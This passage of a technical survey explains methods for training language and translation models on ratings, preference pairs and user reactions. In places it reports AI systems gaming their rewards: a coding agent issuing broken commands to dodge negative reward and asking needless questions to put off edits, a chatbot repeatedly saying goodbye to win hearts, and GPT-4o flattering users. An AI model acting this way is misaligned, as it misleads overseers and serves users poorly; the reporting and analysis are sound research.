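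Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, put the difference in ratings back into the loss. They add the rating, with an adjustable weight, to the reward in the penalised objective and repeat the DPO derivation. The normalising term cancels as before, which leaves

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RDPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \Delta_\theta - \frac{\beta}{\beta_1} \Delta_h\right)$$

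where $\Delta_\theta$ is the gap between the two log-ratios, $\Delta_h$ is the gap between the two ratings, and a smaller $\beta_1$ means more trust in the ratings. In the worked update, $\beta\Delta_\theta$ was 0.3. With $\beta_1 = 0.1$ and equal ratings, the loss is 0.55, as in DPO. With a rating gap of 1, it is 1.10, and the update's weight rises by more than half. With these settings, the formula is the margin loss that Tan and Monz used for ReMedy, applied to an implicit reward.

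A second version, ML-RDPO, keeps the DPO loss and adds a separate term for the ratings:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ML-RDPO}} = -\log \sigma(\beta \Delta_\theta) + \frac{(\Delta_h - \beta \Delta_\theta)^2}{2V}$$

Here $V$ is the assumed variance of the noise in the rating gaps. The extra term pulls the implicit reward gap towards the rating gap, whether it is too large or too small. When two answers are rated equally, the term therefore discourages the policy from learning to prefer one over the other. Because the terms are separate, a developer can leave out the extra term for any pair without ratings.

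The theoretical benefit is greatest when quality varies a lot. If the true reward gap is 5, people choose the worse answer about once in 150 comparisons, and if it is 10, about once in 22,000. Distinguishing these gaps takes an enormous number of comparisons, whereas a reasonably accurate rating shows the difference at once. The known guarantees for DPO therefore contain a term that grows exponentially with the range of rewards. Viano and colleagues prove a bound for ML-RDPO that grows only polynomially, assuming that rating noise is normally distributed.

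For RDPO, they prove that the shortfall from the best policy is at most of the order

$$\sqrt{C \cdot \min\{E_{\text{DPO}},\, E_{\text{ratings}}\}}$$

where $E_{\text{DPO}}$ is the error term in DPO's own guarantee, $E_{\text{ratings}}$ is the mean squared error of the rating gaps, and $C$ measures how well the collected outputs cover what the policy might write. Good ratings therefore improve the guarantee, and bad ones leave it no worse than DPO's. But this requires setting $\beta_1$ according to the ratio of the two errors, which a developer doesn't know. The proofs also assume that the policy network can express the best policy, which is the assumption that Gopalan and colleagues' example violates.

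In experiments on UltraFeedback, Viano and colleagues trained three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and compared their answers with GPT-4's on two benchmarks. RDPO had the highest win rate in three of the six cases and came second or third in the others. ML-RDPO came first in two. Methods that used only comparisons or only ratings did worse in all six. When the researchers swapped the two ratings in up to 30% of pairs, RDPO's performance barely dropped with $\beta_1 = 0.1$ but fell quickly with $\beta_1 = 0.025$, so the promised robustness depends on $\beta_1$. ML-RDPO still beat DPO when only half the pairs had ratings.

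Both losses use the gap between ratings but ignore their level. They distinguish the pair rated 9 and 2 from the other two pairs, but treat 9 and 8 the same as 3 and 2. Viano and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Nath and colleagues had already tried using the level, with a method that sorts answers by fixed thresholds, which were 7 and 4 out of 10 on UltraFeedback. If both answers are good, the method trains the policy to imitate the preferred one without making the other less probable. If both are bad, it only makes the rejected one less probable.

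*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026) combines a margin for the strength of preference with a learned scale for each prompt, since verdicts are noisier on some prompts than on others. One version divides the implicit reward gap by the scale and then subtracts the margin, while the other subtracts the margin before dividing. With a gap of 2, a scale of 2 and a margin of 0.5, the first version gives 0.5 and the second gives 0.75. The second version, with an added correction for length, won 68% and 65% of comparisons with a matched DPO model on two sets of prompts, and its answers were shorter on average. Because the margin, scale and length correction were all added together, these win rates don't show how much the margin contributed.

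Human ratings may not help as much. In Viano and colleagues' study, GPT-4 supplied the ratings and Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged the results. Human ratings are noisier, and adding a margin based on how strongly people said they preferred a response did not improve Wang and colleagues' reward models.

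## Training straight on ratings, without a reward model or pairs

DPO and its variants need two outputs for the same input. A user of a translation service or a chatbot normally sees only one, and may leave a star rating, a thumbs-up or no feedback. A developer who has only ratings of single outputs can fit a reward model to them or train the policy on them directly. The direct methods range from discarding badly rated outputs to lowering the probability of the words that a translator marked as wrong.

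### Filtering and weighting logged outputs

The simplest method is to fine-tune the policy only on outputs that people rated highly. This makes no use of the rejected outputs, and if the cut-off is five stars, it treats a four-star output the same as a one-star output.

A more graded method weights each output by its rating. Suppose an earlier system, $\mu$, produced output $y_t$ for input $x_t$, and a user gave it a rating $\delta_t$, rescaled to between 0 and 1. From $T$ such logged ratings, the developer wants to estimate the average rating that a new policy would receive. In their overview of learning from logs, Kreutzer and colleagues give the standard objective, which they call off-policy because the data come from a different policy than the one in training:

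$$J(\theta) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \delta_t\, \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x_t)}{\mu(y_t \mid x_t)}$$

Training maximises $J$. The ratio corrects for how often the earlier system produced each translation. If that system produced a translation 10% of the time and the new policy would produce it 30% of the time, the ratio multiplies its rating by three.

The correction works only if the earlier system sometimes tried different outputs. Commercial systems rarely do, because they show every user the most probable output to avoid showing a worse one. Then $\mu$ is 1 for every logged output, and the log contains no direct information about the alternatives. Kreutzer and colleagues cite proofs that learning from such logs can be impossible. They think the overlap between outputs may help, because a word that appears in both well-rated and badly rated sentences gives some information about where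 it belongs.

With $\mu = 1$, the objective is just the average of rating times probability, which has an obvious flaw. Suppose the log contains translations of two different sentences, with ratings of 1 and 0.2, and the policy gives each a probability of 10%. Then $J$ is 0.06. It reaches its maximum of 0.6 when both probabilities are 100%, so training makes the bad translation more probable along with the good one. The usual remedy is to divide by the total probability of the logged outputs in the same batch $B$:

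$$J_B(\theta) = \frac{\sum_{b \in B} \delta_b\, \pi_\theta(y_b \mid x_b)}{\sum_{b \in B} \pi_\theta(y_b \mid x_b)}$$

In the example, $J_B$ starts at 0.6. Raising the good translation to 20% increases it to 0.73, raising the bad one to 20% lowers it to 0.47, and raising both equally leaves it unchanged. Ideally, the sum in the denominator would cover the whole log, but with a neural policy that would require rescoring every logged output after each update.

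Another remedy is to subtract the average rating, here 0.6. The two translations then count as +0.4 and −0.4, so training discourages the worse one. A developer can also fit a regression model to the ratings and use it to score new outputs from the policy. This supplies the alternatives missing from the log, but the regression model is a reward model, so the method is no longer direct.

### The eBay ratings

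Kreutzer and colleagues tried all of these methods at eBay. Their 148,000 star ratings covered 69,412 product titles translated by eBay's production system. They wanted to improve a different model, which had never been trained on product titles.

| Training | BLEU |
|---|---|
| None | 28.4 |
| Logged titles weighted by their star ratings | 28.2 |
| Logged titles weighted by randomised ratings | 28.2 |
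| Imitating the titles with five stars | 34.4 |
| Imitating a random selection of the same size | 34.2 |
| Imitating all logged titles | 34.5 |

Weighting by the real ratings did no better than weighting by random ones. Filtering by rating gave a gain of six points, but a random selection of titles gave almost the same gain, and using every title gave slightly more. The differences between these three results are not statistically significant. The policy therefore benefited from seeing how the production system translated product titles, not from the shoppers' ratings. Without the random selection as a baseline, the researchers could easily have attributed the gain to the ratings.

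In the version with a fitted reward model, that model's scores on held-out titles had a correlation of only 0.12 with the shoppers' ratings. The policy trained with it improved on those scores but not on BLEU, and the number of edits needed to turn its output into the reference text rose from 58 to 64 per 100 words. According to Kreutzer and colleagues, the reward model greatly overrated translations with major faults.

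Search clicks worked better. For each title that a shopper had clicked on, the policy sampled several translations, and a fixed rule rewarded words that matched the shopper's query. The researchers combined this reward with ordinary fine-tuning on the logged titles, because the policy would otherwise have learned to write only query words. Compared with training on the same titles without the queries, BLEU rose from 34.4 to 34.5 and edits per 100 words fell from 47.9 to 46.9. These gains are significant but small. The query-match score rose more, from 63% to 68%, as expected, since training rewarded it. Most of the overall improvement again came from the logged translations.

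### Reliable and valid judgements

A judgement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if it reflects the quality that the developer cares about. The eBay ratings seem to have had problems with both reliability and validity.

To check the shoppers' ratings, Kreutzer and colleagues had three bilingual experts rate 1,000 of the titles. The experts' average ratings had almost no correlation with the shoppers' (−0.05), but the experts also hardly agreed with each other (kappa 0.12). Ratings this noisy would correlate weakly with anything, so the low correlation doesn't prove that the shoppers were judging something other than the translation.

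In a second, more informative test, three other annotators looked at 2,000 shopper ratings and judged only whether they agreed with each one. Their kappa was 0.45, and by majority vote they agreed with 42% of the ratings. They tended to accept the high ratings and reject the low ones. For example, shoppers had given one star to a title for a packet of bean seeds that the experts rated 4.7. One would expect this pattern if unhappy shoppers were rating the product or the purchase rather than the title, which is a problem of validity.

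Collecting more ratings solves only one of the problems, as with votes on Arena. Suppose each rating is the sum of three independent parts: the translation's quality, an influence that all raters share, such as an ugly product photo, and the individual rater's noise. Suppose their variances are 1, 1 and 4. Reliability here is the correlation between the average ratings of two separate groups of raters.

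| Ratings averaged per output | Reliability | Correlation with quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| 16 | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 0.71 |

With enough ratings, the average becomes repeatable, but half of its variance still comes from the product photo. A translation model can't exploit this because it can't change the photo, but a policy can exploit influences on the ratings that its outputs do affect, such as a chatbot's tone.

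### Kahneman-Tversky Optimization: good or bad labels

Many products collect only a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) proposed a loss for such data called Kahneman-Tversky Optimization. It is named after Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory describes how people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point.

As in DPO, let $r = \log(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_0(y \mid x))$ be the log-ratio between the policy and the starting model. The loss for one output is

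$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}} = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\left[1 - \sigma(\beta(r - z_0))\right] & \text{if the output is good} \\ \lambda_U\left[1 - \sigma(\beta(z_0 - r))\right] & \text{if the output is bad} \end{cases}$$

The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ set how much the good and bad outputs count, respectively. The reference point $z_0$ takes the place of the other output in a DPO pair. It is the policy's average log-ratio over its own outputs, which is the KL divergence.

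With $\beta = 0.1$ and both weights at 1, a good output has a loss of 0.5 at the start of training, because its log-ratio and the reference point are both 0. If its log-ratio rises to 2 and the reference point rises to 0.5, the loss falls to $1 - \sigma(0.15) = 0.46$. But if the policy's average log-ratio also rises to 2, so does the reference point, and the loss returns to 0.5. To lower the loss on good outputs, the policy has to raise their log-ratios by more than it raises its average log-ratio.

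Computing $z_0$ exactly would require sampling from the policy, which is slow. Ethayarajh and colleagues instead match each input in a batch with the output for another input, average the log-ratios of these mismatched pairs, and replace a negative average with 0. This estimate is biased but takes little compute. Without the reference point $z_0$, a 7-billion-parameter model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 53.5 to 49.5.

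Thumbs data are often unbalanced, and the weights can correct for this. The researchers recommend choosing them so that the total weight of the good outputs is 1 to 1.5 times that of the bad ones. With ten bad outputs for every good one, that means a $\lambda_D$ of 10 to 15 and a $\lambda_U$ of 1. In one test, they discarded 90% of the good outputs and adjusted the weights this way, and the resulting policy still did better than one trained with DPO on all the pairs.

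KTO matched or beat DPO in most of the comparisons. On UltraFeedback, DPO scored 40.0 on GSM8K and KTO scored 53.5. Ethayarajh and colleagues had split UltraFeedback's pairs for KTO by labelling every preferred output good and every rejected output bad. To check whether KTO was still benefiting from the pairs, they repeated the test with only one output per input, and KTO scored 50.0. On another dataset, KTO with one output per input used 72% less data than DPO. GPT-4 preferred KTO's outputs to the dataset's own good answers 63% of the time, compared with 60% for DPO's, but each figure is uncertain by almost 4 points, so this shows only that KTO did about as well as DPO. The researchers also ran a human evaluation and report that KTO's lead over DPO was larger there.

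One possible reason KTO can do better than DPO with less information is that the two losses treat outputs that contradict the policy differently. The size of a KTO update is proportional to $\sigma(u)(1 - \sigma(u))$, where $u$ is $\beta(r - z_0)$ for a good output. This factor is 0.25 when $u = 0$ but only 0.007 when $u = -5$, so KTO almost ignores a "good" output that the policy has made very improbable. By contrast, DPO's weight at a margin of −5 is 0.99, close to its maximum. Ignoring the output helps if its label is wrong, but if the label is right and the example is merely hard, the policy fails to learn something it needs. The researchers therefore expect DPO to work better on pairs with little noise, and KTO on noisy or contradictory ones.

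They also prove a result about contradictory preferences, but it is less persuasive. If the starting model strongly favours the output that a minority prefers, DPO's best policy can still favour it, whereas a KTO update moves probability towards the majority's choice. This compares DPO's end point with the direction of a KTO step. A DPO update from the starting model also moves towards the majority's choice.

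KTO requires neither a reward model nor preference pairs. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization*, a 2025 paper, has since adapted its loss for diffusion language models. KTO is robust to random errors in the ratings, but if users consistently approve of flattery, it cannot distinguish flattery from quality.

### Training with Annotations: learning from marked errors

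A single verdict on a whole output doesn't show which words earned it. MQM annotations do, and Zhang and colleagues developed Training with Annotations (TWA) to use them directly. They give the example of a sentence whose correct translation is "Give me an example of a blessing in adversity". The system wrote "Give me a story about a blessing in disguise", and an annotator marked "a story about" and "disguise" as errors. TWA treats the parts of this translation in three ways:

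- It makes "Give me" more probable, as ordinary fine-tuning would, because this text is correct and comes before any error.
- It makes "a story about" and "disguise" less probable.
- It ignores "a blessing in". These words are correct, but they follow an error that the improved policy should no longer make, so the policy would rarely have to continue from that point.

The loss for one translation is

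$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TWA}} = -\sum_{t\, \in\, \text{correct text before the first error}} \log p_t \;-\; \sum_{s\, \in\, \text{errors}} w_s \log\Big(1 - \prod_{t \in s} p_t\Big)$$

where $p_t$ is the policy's probability for token $t$ given everything before it, and $w_s$ is the error's MQM weight, with non-translations cut to 5.

Suppose "disguise" is a major error, with a weight of 5, and consists of the tokens "dis" and "guise". The policy gives "dis" a probability of 0.2 and "guise" a probability of 0.9 after "dis". The span's probability is $0.2 \times 0.9 = 0.18$, and its loss is $-5\log(1 - 0.18) \approx 0.99$. If it were a minor error, its loss would be 0.20. If training lowers the probability of "dis" to 0.02, the span's probability drops to 0.018 and the loss to 0.09, even if "guise" stays at 0.9.

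That is the reason for multiplying the probabilities instead of penalising each token separately. "Guise" is a sensible way to continue after "dis", and the mistake was to begin the word. The gradient on a token's raw score, before it is converted to a probability, is proportional to $1 - p_t$, so it is eight times stronger for "dis" than for "guise", and no one has to write rules about which words in a marked span are at fault.

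#### Results on WMT data

Zhang and colleagues trained a translation model with 602 million parameters on annotations from WMT's 2020 and 2021 evaluations. The annotations covered about 28,000 translations of 2,900 English texts into German, and about 31,000 translations from Chinese into English. Most of the translations came from better systems than the one being trained, so imitation alone should help. In the table, lower MetricX scores and higher COMET scores are better. The first four rows use only the systems' translations, while the last four add human reference translations.

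| Training | MetricX, English to German | COMET, English to German | MetricX, Chinese to English | COMET, Chinese to English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.20 | 0.429 | 4.94 | 0.066 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 3.57 | 0.481 | 4.25 | 0.255 |
| DPO | 3.79 | 0.455 | 4.07 | 0.113 |
| TWA | 2.94 | 0.507 | 4.09 | 0.277 |
| Plain fine-tuning, with references | 3.16 | 0.491 | 4.09 | 0.271 |
| DPO, with references | 3.56 | 0.442 | 4.06 | 0.113 |
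| Fine-tuning on error-free translations and references | 2.95 | 0.499 | 4.00 | 0.289 |
| TWA, with references | 2.88 | 0.513 | 3.97 | 0.290 |

From English into German, TWA clearly beat plain fine-tuning and DPO. A simple filter, which kept only the references and the translations with no marked errors for fine-tuning, came much closer. It scored 2.95 against TWA's 2.88 (lower is better), a significant difference. From Chinese into English, though, the two methods had practically the same COMET score. TWA's main practical advantage may be that it reached 2.94 without any reference translations.

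The researchers also added TWA's components one at a time. From English into German, imitating all the translations lowered the MetricX score from 4.20 to 3.57. Leaving out the marked errors lowered it to 3.49, and penalising them instead lowered it to 3.33. Also ignoring the correct text after the first error lowered it to 2.94, the largest gain from the annotations. From Chinese into English, this last step didn't change the MetricX score and slightly lowered COMET. Nobody has explained why, so it's uncertain how far the German gain would carry over to other languages.

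The form of the penalty also mattered. Minimising $\log p$ of the span instead gave a German score of 3.48. That penalty has no lower limit, so training can always lower the loss by making an already improbable error less probable, whereas TWA's penalty approaches zero as the error becomes improbable.

DPO may have been at a disadvantage. Its developers recommend fine-tuning on the preferred outputs first when the outputs come from other systems, as the annotated translations did. Zhang and colleagues appear to have started from the pretrained model instead. They did try several ways of building the pairs. Always using the reference as the preferred translation made the model worse than no training, with scores between 5.5 and 6.3.

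A bigger weakness is that the researchers evaluated the results only with automatic metrics. MetricX was trained on the same 2020 and 2021 annotations, so it may favour a policy that avoids the errors those annotators marked, including any that other readers wouldn't mind. The researchers also used the two metrics to decide when to stop training. COMET wasn't trained on these annotations, and it also ranked TWA first from English into German, so a real improvement is likely, though we don't know how much of it people would notice.

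A reward model that marks errors in new translations would allow reinforcement learning, but Zhang and colleagues found one hard to build. Their better attempt used Gemini 1.5 Pro, with annotated translations of the same source text as examples. Human annotators had marked only 14% of the characters it marked as errors, and it found 29% of the characters they had marked. Newer models are probably better at this, but when the model is this inaccurate, training directly on the human marks avoids a lot of noise.

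#### Marking what is right

*Learning from Chunk-based Feedback in Neural Machine Translation* (Petrushkov, Khadivi and Matusov, 2018) had earlier suggested, for eBay, letting users highlight the correct parts of a translation instead of the mistakes. Training then raises the probability of the highlighted words and ignores the others. Unlike TWA, this method also reinforces correct words that follow a mistake.

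In English-to-Spanish translation, training with these highlights reached a BLEU score of 38.8, compared with 36.2 for the best use of whole-sentence feedback and 35.6 for training on the same translations without feedback. The highlights came from a program that compared translations with reference texts, not from users, so the experiment shows how much accurate highlights would help. Leaving a quarter of the correct words unhighlighted did no harm, but BLEU fell to 37.2 when a quarter of the highlighted words were wrong, and the benefit disappeared when half were wrong.

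### Learning from users of deployed products

Several companies now train on users' reactions. Unlike translators following a guideline, who judge what they were asked to judge, users react for their own reasons.

The code editor Cursor has a feature called Tab that suggests the programmer's next edit. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how they train it on whether users accept the suggestions, without a reward model. In a simplified version of their scheme, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25 and showing nothing 0. If a suggestion's chance of acceptance is $p$, its expected reward is

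$$0.75p - 0.25(1 - p) = p - 0.25$$

so the policy does best by making a suggestion only when that chance exceeds 25%. Each update raises the probability of an action in proportion to its reward. This needs no correction for an earlier system's habits if the data come from the current policy, so the company puts a new version in front of users and collects their reactions within about two hours.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since $0.79 \times 1.28 \approx 1.01$, users accepted about as many suggestions as before and had fewer to dismiss. Acceptance is a fairly valid signal here because the feature exists to propose edits that programmers want, but programmers can still accept edits with bugs they overlook.

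The signal is less clear for longer tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a similar approach for Cursor's coding agent, which also draws rewards from users' responses to the live model. According to a summary by the news aggregator daily.dev, users kept the agent's edits 2.3% more often and sent 3.1% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. But the agent also learned to issue broken commands that escaped a negative reward, and to ask needless questions to put off risky edits. Direct training avoids the errors of a fitted reward model, but the rule that turns behaviour into rewards is still a proxy for quality.

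#### Love reactions at Meta

Meta did use a reward model, which Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*. They trained it to predict whether a user of the Meta AI chatbot would mark a reply with a heart, which happens to about one reply in a thousand. The training data contained a million replies, 10% of them with hearts. In a test on ten versions of the chatbot, the model's average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts that each version received from users.

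They then trained the chatbot on three reward models at once, for helpfulness, safety and hearts, and tested different weights for the hearts on live users:

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +10% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The reward model correctly predicted that users would give more hearts. But users tend to leave a heart when a conversation ends pleasantly, and replies containing "bye" had received hearts twice as often as other replies. The chatbot became more cheerful, asked about half as many follow-up questions, and at the highest weight sometimes repeatedly said goodbye to a user who was still typing. The reward model was also poor at telling true answers from false ones.

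Developers can thus predict the average rate of hearts across many users very reliably, but hearts validly measure only a narrow kind of satisfaction. The correlation of 0.95 also came from versions that Meta had not trained to earn hearts, so it did not predict the goodbyes. Han and colleagues recommend using the score only alongside checks of helpfulness, accuracy and safety.

#### The sycophantic GPT-4o

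In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days after the rollout was complete because the model had become sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists several changes that may have combined to cause this, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, and that users' ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers.

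OpenAI does not specify whether it trained the policy directly on users' thumbs ratings or first trained a reward model to predict them. It probably used a reward model in some form, because the company describes reinforcement learning in which reward signals score answers the model has just written, which no user has rated yet. Errors in that reward model could have made the problem worse, but even one that predicted the ratings perfectly would have rewarded agreeable answers.

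The warning signs before the release fit the same distinction. Tests with a small share of users went well, as did most automatic evaluations, but none of the release checks measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI went with the user results and later called this the wrong decision. The user tests could not have settled whether the expert testers were right, because they relied partly on thumbs ratings and so shared whatever bias the training signal had. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement from a few days earlier, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Thumbs ratings were still informative, since a thumbs-down usually meant that something had gone wrong. The episode doesn't show how much they contributed to the sycophancy, because OpenAI had changed several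 things at once.

#### Replies and side-by-side choices

Chatbot users also reveal what they think of a response in their next message, for example by pointing out a mistake. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) lists several ways to turn these conversations into training data, including preference pairs, graded satisfaction labels and estimated rewards. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) uses the messages more directly. It compares the model's original behaviour with what the same model would have done if it had already seen the user's next message, and trains the model towards the behaviour informed by that message. This method needs neither a reward model nor labels. Training on real conversations this way improved scores on instruction-following benchmarks without harming other abilities.

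The evidence on such feedback is mixed. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found that using the content of users' replies helped on short, human-designed questions but not on longer, more complex ones. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, attribute the weak results to the evaluation. They had models revise answers with and without the user's feedback, partly on artificial data where the right answer was known. Revisions that used the feedback fixed the problem much more often, but language-model judges often preferred the worse answer when the fix was possible only with the feedback. The experiment shows that the feedback contains useful information, which is necessary but not sufficient for training on it to work.

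Some chatbots occasionally show two answers and ask which is better. Many users click carelessly, and *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) proposes a way to find them. The two answers come from different models, one known to be better. If attentive people prefer the better model's answer 74% of the time, a user who picks it 50% of the time is probably choosing at random, and one who picks it 62% of the time is attentive about half the time. Cai and Li drop the least attentive users and train with DPO on the remaining choices, without a reward model.

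In their experiments, this raised the trained model's win rate over the starting model by 1 to 6 percentage points. But the users were simulated, and a reward model made their choices when they were paying attention. This setup guarantees that attentive users are right, which is the assumption most in doubt with real people. The filter treats users as unreliable when they fail to favour the better model. If that model also flatters more, a user who always rewards flattery will pass as highly attentive.

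## Learning from small annotated datasets

Most research groups and translation departments have only a few hundred or a few thousand judgements to learn from, often left over from an evaluation. A dataset can be too small in several ways, and a remedy for one may not help with another.

| Shortage | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Few inputs | The model memorises the judged sentences and learns little about others |
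| Few outputs per input | Nobody has judged the best translation, so nothing points training towards it |
| Disagreement between annotators | The model partly fits one person's taste, or a slip |
| Judgements of an older system | The verdicts concern mistakes that the current policy no longer makes |

Asking more people about the same translations, for example, reduces the effect of disagreement but doesn't help with the other shortages.

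*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) proves that if a good output can never appear in the comparisons, a DPO update leaves its probability unchanged. The theorem treats outputs as if they were separate. In a real network the probability does change, as the example of "I delivered my standard speech" showed, but no verdict determines whether it rises or falls.

### Annotator agreement

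The share of cases in which two people agree is a poor measure of reliability, because some agreement is luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Suppose two annotators make the same choice in 74% of pairs. If each picks the first answer half the time, the expected agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.48. If each picks it 80% of the time, the expected agreement rises to 68% and kappa falls to 0.19. For ratings, researchers often use a weighted version of kappa in which a disagreement between 0 and 4 counts 16 times as much as one between 0 and 1.

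Krippendorff's alpha works for any number of raters:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

For ratings, $D_o$ is the average squared difference between two people's ratings of the same output, and $D_e$ is the average squared difference between two ratings drawn at random from the whole dataset. Both agreement measures are 1 when people agree perfectly and about 0 when they agree no more than expected by chance.

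Published figures for how well annotators agree on chatbot answers vary widely. *HelpSteer2* (2024) reports a weighted kappa of 0.47 for helpfulness at first, and 0.71 after reviewers had checked every annotation at least twice. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) converted the individual ratings from the same project into preferences and found agreement of 0.39, and 0.27 for another dataset. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) reports 0.89 for 40,476 comparisons. These figures can depend as much on how the data was cleaned as on the annotators, as the filtering of HelpSteer2-Preference showed, and someone with 400 pairs has too few to drop many.

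The alternative to dropping judgements is to average them. If single ratings have an agreement of $\alpha$ and the raters' errors are independent, the reliability of an average over $k$ raters is approximately

$$R_k = \frac{k\alpha}{1 + (k-1)\alpha}$$

With $\alpha = 0.28$, three raters give 0.54, five give 0.66 and 16 give 0.86. But every repeated judgement could have gone to a new translation instead. Suppose a developer can pay for 1,000 ratings and has plenty of unjudged translations. In ordinary regression, the error of the fitted scorer is proportional to

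$$\frac{u + e/k}{1{,}000/k} = \frac{uk + e}{1{,}000}$$

where $e$ is the variance of the raters' noise and $u$ the variance in quality that the scorer can't capture. This is lowest when $k = 1$. If noise makes up 72% of the variance in ratings and the scorer misses half of the rest, five ratings each for 200 translations produce 65% more error than one rating each for 1,000. So for training, it is usually better to spread the ratings out. Averaging makes more sense for a test set, where each score has to be trustworthy, or when translations are scarcer than raters. Some overlap is also necessary to find out whether the raters agree at all.

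### Eight hundred translations, judged in two ways

Kreutzer and colleagues ran the closest thing to a controlled comparison of ratings and pairwise judgements on a small dataset. They wanted to adapt a German-to-English system, trained on 5.9 million general sentence pairs, to TED talks. Sixteen students rated 800 translations on a five-point scale, while 14 others compared the same translations in 400 pairs. Both groups saw a quarter of their items twice, so the researchers could check whether each person judged consistently.

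| Krippendorff's alpha | Ratings | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Between students | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Between students, ratings standardised per person | 0.28 | – |
| Students with themselves | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Between the most self-consistent students | 0.51 (8 of 16) | 0.39 (5 of 14) |

Students found comparing slightly easier than rating, but they agreed with each other no more when comparing. They agreed with themselves more when comparing, though this could be due to chance (p = 0.16). Standardising the ratings made a significant difference, which suggests that some students were stricter than others.

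People disagreed for different reasons in the two tasks. In the rating task, they disagreed about a translation that was fluent but had dropped a whole sentence, since people weigh omissions differently. In the comparison task, they disagreed when both versions had similar faults. For example, students split almost evenly on which was the better description of pension plans, "offered the people something between two to 59 different funds" or "offered people anything between two to 59 different funds".

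The researchers then trained the system in three ways. One used the logged ratings directly, with the batch-weighted objective from the previous section. The other two fitted a reward model, either to the ratings by regression or to the comparisons with the Bradley-Terry loss, and trained the policy on its scores. They also repeated each experiment with simulated judgements, computed by comparing the translations with reference texts. The table gives BLEU scores on TED talks.

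| Training signal | Human judgements | Simulated judgements |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0 | 27.0 |
| Logged scores of the 800 translations | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Reward model fitted to comparisons | 27.8 | 27.8 |
| Reward model fitted to ratings | 28.1 | 28.2 |
| Reference-based score for every new translation | – | 32.5 |

The two columns are almost the same, so disagreement between the students can't have been the main obstacle. Even with judgements free of human noise, produced by a metric closely related to the final test metric, direct training scored at most 27.5. It lacked feedback on other translations. With an unlimited supply of that feedback, the score rose to 32.5.

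The averaging formula explains why removing inconsistent raters didn't help. If every student rated every translation, averaging all 16 students' ratings would give a reliability of 0.86, and averaging those of the eight most consistent would give 0.89. For comparisons, keeping only five of the 14 students would lower reliability from 0.81 to 0.76. Filtering likewise slightly improved the fitted reward model based on ratings and slightly harmed the one based on comparisons. The policy trained with the filtered ratings still scored 28.1.

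Ratings worked better than comparisons here, but the test favoured ratings. The same 800 translations yield 800 ratings but only 400 comparisons, and only ratings can be standardised.

#### Why a reward model can help when data are scarce

A reward model trained on few judgements is bound to be poor. On held-out translations, the model fitted to ratings had a rank correlation of only 0.22 in absolute value with the number of edits needed to match the reference text. It could still help because it scored five new samples per source sentence, and random errors partly cancel over many updates. Direct training used only the logged translations and overfitted to them. The researchers also sampled conservatively so that the policy wouldn't produce translations unlike any in the reward model's training data.

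Another advantage is that a reward model can also learn from automatically scored examples of a related task. The researchers had the general system produce nine translations of each of 10,000 sentences from outside the TED data, and scored the resulting 90,000 translations with BLEU against existing references. These examples made up about 80% of the reward model's training batches and kept it from memorising the students' judgements.

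The 90,000 metric-scored examples also make the result harder to interpret. Nobody tested a reward model trained on them alone, so it's unclear how much of the gain from 27.0 to 28.1 came from the students' ratings. Direct training didn't have these examples, so its lower score is partly due to having less data. The experiment shows that a small set of human ratings plus a large set of metric scores can improve a translation system, but it is weaker evidence for what 800 human ratings can do by themselves.

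The outcome measure was also BLEU. Two other metrics agreed with it, but they also compare translations with references, and no people judged the final system. The gain of 1.1 points is encouraging, but an engineer with 800 ratings should keep some of the budget for having people judge the resulting translations.

Quality mattered more than quantity, in any case. The reward model fitted to eBay's 148,000 star ratings had made translations worse.

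### Choosing what to label and what to keep

If the budget covers only some of the available prompts, it makes sense to leave out those where a verdict would teach the model little. When a chatbot answers "Are you an AI assistant?", its answers hardly differ. Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, measure this by sampling $n$ answers to a prompt and scoring them with an existing reward model:

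$$\text{PVar} = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i \neq j} \left(\sigma(r_i - r_j) - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2$$

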